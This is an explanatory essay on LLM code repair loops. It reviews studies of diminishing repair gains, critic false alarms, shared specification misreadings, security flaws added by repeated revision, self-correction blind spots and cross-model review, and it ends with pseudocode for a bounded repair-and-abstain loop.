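Repair loops make most of their progress in the first two or three rounds. After that, if the loop runs without the ground truth, the share of correct programs drifts towards the level at which each round breaks as many programs as it fixes. That level may be lower than where the loop started. This has several separate causes, and another round of critique does little to fix most of them.

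### The easy errors go first

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly the gains shrink. They gave 18 models one draft and up to five repairs on each HumanEval problem, and fitted the effectiveness of attempt $t$ to the curve

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $E_0$ is the share of problems solved by the first draft and $\lambda$ is the rate of decline. The number of attempts before a model loses $\theta$% of its initial effectiveness is then

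$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{100}{100-\theta}.$$

For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, $\lambda$ is 0.97, so each repair attempt is about 38% as effective as the one before, and the model has lost 80% of its effectiveness by the second. Most models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. The curve fitted 13 models very well and three badly, including a version of GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no curve because it went from 93.9% to 100% within two attempts.

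A model that debugs equally well in every round would produce a curve similar to the one Adnan and Kuhn describe as a loss of debugging capability, because hard problems make up a larger share of the remaining failures after each round. The same happens when a model writes fresh drafts. If a repair works 60% of the time on half of the faulty programs and 5% of the time on the rest, the first four rounds repair 32.5%, 21%, 13% and 9% of the programs that are still faulty. Each rate is about two-thirds of the previous one, which is close to an exponential decline.

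### A misreading that writer and critic share

If the writer and the critic both interpret "the date" in the archive's specification as the first date in a line, the critic will approve the program no matter how many times it checks it.

In Dong's (2026) *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, repeated reading caught more faulty programs, but the gains came slowly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and Dong kept the 110 that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra then read each program eight times, independently and without seeing the hidden tests. In one reading, it flagged 10.7% of the programs as bad enough to block. Across all eight, it flagged 30.0% at least once, with the eighth reading still adding 1.9 percentage points.

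Three model families did not flag 57 of the 110 programs in any reading. Two model raters judged that for 44 of these, the specification did not settle what the program should do in the case that the hidden tests checked. Dong had the raters classify the programs after seeing the results, so 44 is a rough figure. Critics can still find some of these faults. With forty readings by six model families, 43 of the 68 programs whose faults the raters attributed to an unclear specification were flagged at least once.

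Programs written independently share mistakes too. In a well-known 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to a range of coding agents and ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from a few hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. A critic has only those same passages to go on, but a clearer sentence or one more reference example can fix them.

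### Sound code that the critic objects to

Extra readings also produce more false alarms. In Dong's experiment, the eight readings that caught 30.0% of the faulty programs also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Suppose 1,000 programs pass their visible tests and 100 of them are faulty. At those rates, eight readings would flag 30 faulty programs and 144 correct ones, so about five in six flags would be false.

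The wording of the task can greatly change these rates. In a second study, Dong had the same critic check single steps of scientific programs. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem, the critic flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes because the step did not solve the entire problem. When the prompt named the step as what to check, the critic flagged 36.0% of the correct steps, but it also flagged fewer of the faulty ones, 72.8% instead of 87.7%.

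Reviewing work twice in the same conversation may be less accurate than reviewing it once. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them programs, and compared ways of reviewing them. When Claude reviewed its work once in the conversation that produced it, its F1 score was 27.1%. A second pass in the same conversation found fewer errors and raised more false alarms, and scored 21.7%. A single review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. This result needs repeating, because Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the original outputs. Song also threw out one run whose findings may not have been in the model's own words.

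### Security flaws that revisions add

A revision can pass every test and still remove a safeguard that no test covers. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that had passed security checks. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row with each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 programs. They then checked these for flaws using scanning tools and human reviewers.

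| What the prompt asked for | Security flaws found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster or leaner code | 124 | 37 |
| "Improvement" in general | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 flaws in the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. These averages are easier to interpret than the 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds reported in the abstract, because the original programs had no known flaws and a percentage rise can't start from zero. In one case, a model asked for faster code removed a bounds check in the first round and had built its own unsafe memory manager by the seventh.

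The security prompts are the closest to self-critique. About 27% of those rounds made the program safer overall, mostly in the first three, but later rounds added subtler flaws, such as custom replacements for standard encryption functions. Some of the decline under the other prompts occurred because new features added more code, and so more places for a flaw. The study did not have GPT-4o write the larger program in one go for comparison.

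*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, the scanner Semgrep found more flaws than at the start in 43.7% of the runs, and in 28.6% of those with security prompts. The researchers then tested three other models, counting only serious flaws. The count rose in 10.5% of runs with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These figures exclude minor flaws, so they don't show that the three models were safer than GPT-4o.

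### The model's own earlier work

A model may have the knowledge to correct an error and still let it stand because the error is in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's reply, which the model then continued. If $p_{\text{own}}$ and $p_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model goes on to reach the right answer, the *blind spot* is

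$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{user}}}.$$

Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often already capable of making the correction. Tsui traces the problem to training data in which people rarely make a mistake and then correct it. Further training on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many with corrections, cut one model's blind spot by 76.0%.

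The 64.5% applies to errors that Tsui inserted. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, even when those errors were presented as someone else's. Many repair loops already paste the program into a new prompt, which should avoid part of the problem. But in Song's experiment, reviewing in a fresh session raised F1 by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

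Including the failed program in the prompt can still tie the model to a bad approach, as the comparisons with fresh attempts showed. As a remedy, Adnan and Kuhn tested clearing the prompt once a model had lost 50% or 80% of its initial effectiveness and restarting from the problem statement, while keeping the total at six attempts.

| Problems solved | No restart | Restart after 50% loss | Restart after 80% loss |
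|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |

All nine models in the full comparison did better with the later restart, and seven did better with the earlier one. If the decline occurred only because the remaining problems were harder, clearing the prompt should not have helped. The smaller gains are weak evidence, since solving one more HumanEval problem adds 0.6 points.

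### Correct advice that the writer doesn't use

A good critic can't help if the model being critiqued doesn't act on its comments. When Jiang and colleagues gave models advice from a critic that had the correct answers, accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, the best models ended 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by following all the sound advice. On GPQA, they ended 3–8% below it.

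To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions Claude 3.7 never solved in four of the datasets. Claude failed to apply clear, correct advice in 63–100% of these cases, depending on the dataset and whether it used extended reasoning. Poor advice accounted for up to 31%. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications in a sample. The 100% figures include AIME, which has only 30 questions, so they cover few cases.

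The cause remains unclear. The models' confidence in their first answers, the familiarity of the topic and the length of the solution all failed to predict which errors would persist. Different models also got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told that these were wrong. Having a model generate 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target. A repair loop that can't see the ground truth could similarly discard programs that have already failed a visible test.

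There is less evidence on code. When Dong added one sentence to the critic's instructions, "find what the visible tests do not cover", the critic flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. After one revision of these programs and 56 sound ones, the share that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the added sentence, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.9 to 12.1. The experiment can't show whether the additional comments were poor guides to a repair or the writer made poor use of them.

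### Whether a different model helps

Using a second model as the critic is an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes and bias toward earlier work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 recent contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then submitted a final program without running any code.

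| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Faulty drafts repaired | Sound drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Using a different model as the reviewer gave the best result for one writer and the worst for the other, so the change of model can't have been what mattered most. Claude's greater strength at these problems is a better explanation, though as a reviewer of GPT-5.5's drafts it led GPT-5.5 by only six problems. GPT-5.5 also tended to replace working methods when it was unsure. In one case, it replaced a correct sorted-list solution with a new design that failed. The prompt may have encouraged this, because the reviewer had to write out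 a final program every time instead of first deciding whether to change anything.

When both models are available, the stronger one is more useful writing the code than reviewing it. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems at $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer solved 89.7% at $0.44 each.

Song's results support this. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.3% when reviewing Claude's work, which was not significantly better than the 28.6% Claude scored when reviewing its own work in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper reviewer, scored 24.0%. Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. One review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors in total, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair found only four percentage points more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, a difference that could be due to chance. On the ten programs, Claude's reviews of its own work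 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's reviews.

Different models overlap so much because they tend to fail on the same problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and when they are more accurate. Song reports that on one leaderboard of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If more accurate models continue to make more similar errors, a second model's opinion will become less independent as models improve.

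Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Five programs voting together were fully correct 91% of the time, compared with 88% for one program. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, while groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Mixing models therefore helps, but much less than it would if their programs failed independently.

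Pooling readings from different models also produces more false alarms. Dong pooled twenty readings from three model families, which together caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and flagged 36.0% of the sound ones. Among the 1,000 programs in the earlier example, moving from eight readings by one model to the pooled twenty would catch 18 more faulty programs and wrongly flag 180 more sound ones. That could be worthwhile if a person or a test checks each flag before anyone changes the code, but it would be harmful in a loop that acts on every flag.

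Comparisons between critics also depend on whether any comment counts as an objection, or only one rated serious enough to block the program. Dong tried a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code, and it blocked far fewer faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra did. When any comment counted, the same-company model flagged 59.1% of faulty programs and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 34.5%, but the same-company model also commented on 34.0% of the sound ones.

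### What newer models have changed

Much of the pessimism about self-correction comes from results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which became less accurate on reasoning questions when they reviewed their answers without being told which were right. GPT-5.5 raised its own programs' score by 12.9 points under similar conditions, without test results or the ability to run the code. Some of that gain may come from formatting fixes, since at least one successful review by Claude only removed marks that had stopped the scorer from reading the program. Even so, some strong models can now repair code through prompting alone on problems they don't already solve.

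Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own code, but it broke only 3 of 106 correct programs. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model had already done most of the checking before it answered. It took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, self-critique is still useful, but reasoning models do it before they produce a first draft, so a separate round has little left to find.

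Tsui's results support this, since reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning recovered from 91.6% of the errors inserted in its own school-mathematics solutions and 88.9% of those in the user's message. Critics are also improving. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of Dong's faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra, with a similar false-alarm rate. It still missed two-thirds of them, but these programs were selected because they had passed the visible tests despite their faults.

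Reasoning models are largely no longer blind to their own errors, and the best ones rarely damage correct code. Shared misreadings and hidden security flaws have been harder to eliminate. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared 32 models from seven families over three successive releases. Newer models wrote safer code overall, but every family still produced programs that worked but were insecure, and the newest proprietary models did worse than earlier ones on some memory and integer errors.

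### When to stop without the ground truth

The simplest rule is to stop after a small, fixed number of rounds. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three before a person reviews the code, and the auditing system that Dong tested allows three by default. In the Debugging Decay Index, 15 of the 17 models with a fitted curve had lost 80% of their initial effectiveness after two to five repairs. The best number depends on the model and the task, so it is better to choose it using development data.

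Another rule is to undo any revision that passes fewer visible tests than the version before it. This protects only the behaviour that those tests cover. Chen and colleagues compared several such rules with GPT-5-Nano, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for security problems that the scanner could not detect.

| Which revisions the loop keeps | Runs with more serious flaws, by scanner | Runs with more hidden security problems |
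|---|---|---|
| All of them | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Those that pass the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Those with no new scanner warnings | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Those that pass both checks | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Those that also keep listed safeguards and stay small | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The rise from 12.5% to 22.9% may be partly chance, and the last column relies on one model's judgment. But a single gate clearly didn't prevent the hidden damage. In one run, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that checked user input, and the scanner raised no warning. The full system in the last row lists such functions in advance and rejects any revision that removes them. Because it is this strict, it completed only 77% of the requested changes.

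When a revision makes things worse or the rounds run out, a fresh draft is usually a better use of the next attempt than another repair. The last option is to abstain, which means returning no program or passing the task to a person. The four rules fit into one loop:

```
repair_blind(spec, tests):
    best = none
    for draft = 1 to 2:
        c = write(spec)                  # no earlier attempts in the prompt
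        for round = 1 to 3:
            if c passes all tests and the critic finds no fault:
                return c
            new = revise(c)
            if new passes fewer tests than c:
                break                    # undo, then start afresh
            c = new
        best = whichever of best and c passes more tests
    if best passes all tests: return best
    return "no answer"
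```

The loop writes at most eight programs and can return one that the critic still objects to. This is deliberate, because most objections to a program that passes its tests may be false alarms. A team with stricter needs could send any such program to a person instead.

How readily to abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong program does $w$ times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance that the program is right exceeds $w/(1+w)$, which is 80% for $w = 4$. The team can estimate this chance from how often similar programs were right on the development data, without using the held-out labels.

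A labelling program can also abstain on individual items. The archive could run three independently written date functions and leave a line blank unless at least two agree. In the missile-launch experiment, voting reduced average failures from 387 per million inputs for one program to 131 for three, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures. Voting can't help when all three functions share a misreading. But if one returns the first date in a line and another returns the last, the staff learn that their specification is unclear without revealing any labels. If lines can be left blank, the score has to include the share of blank lines, because a function that answered only the easiest lines could be right every time.
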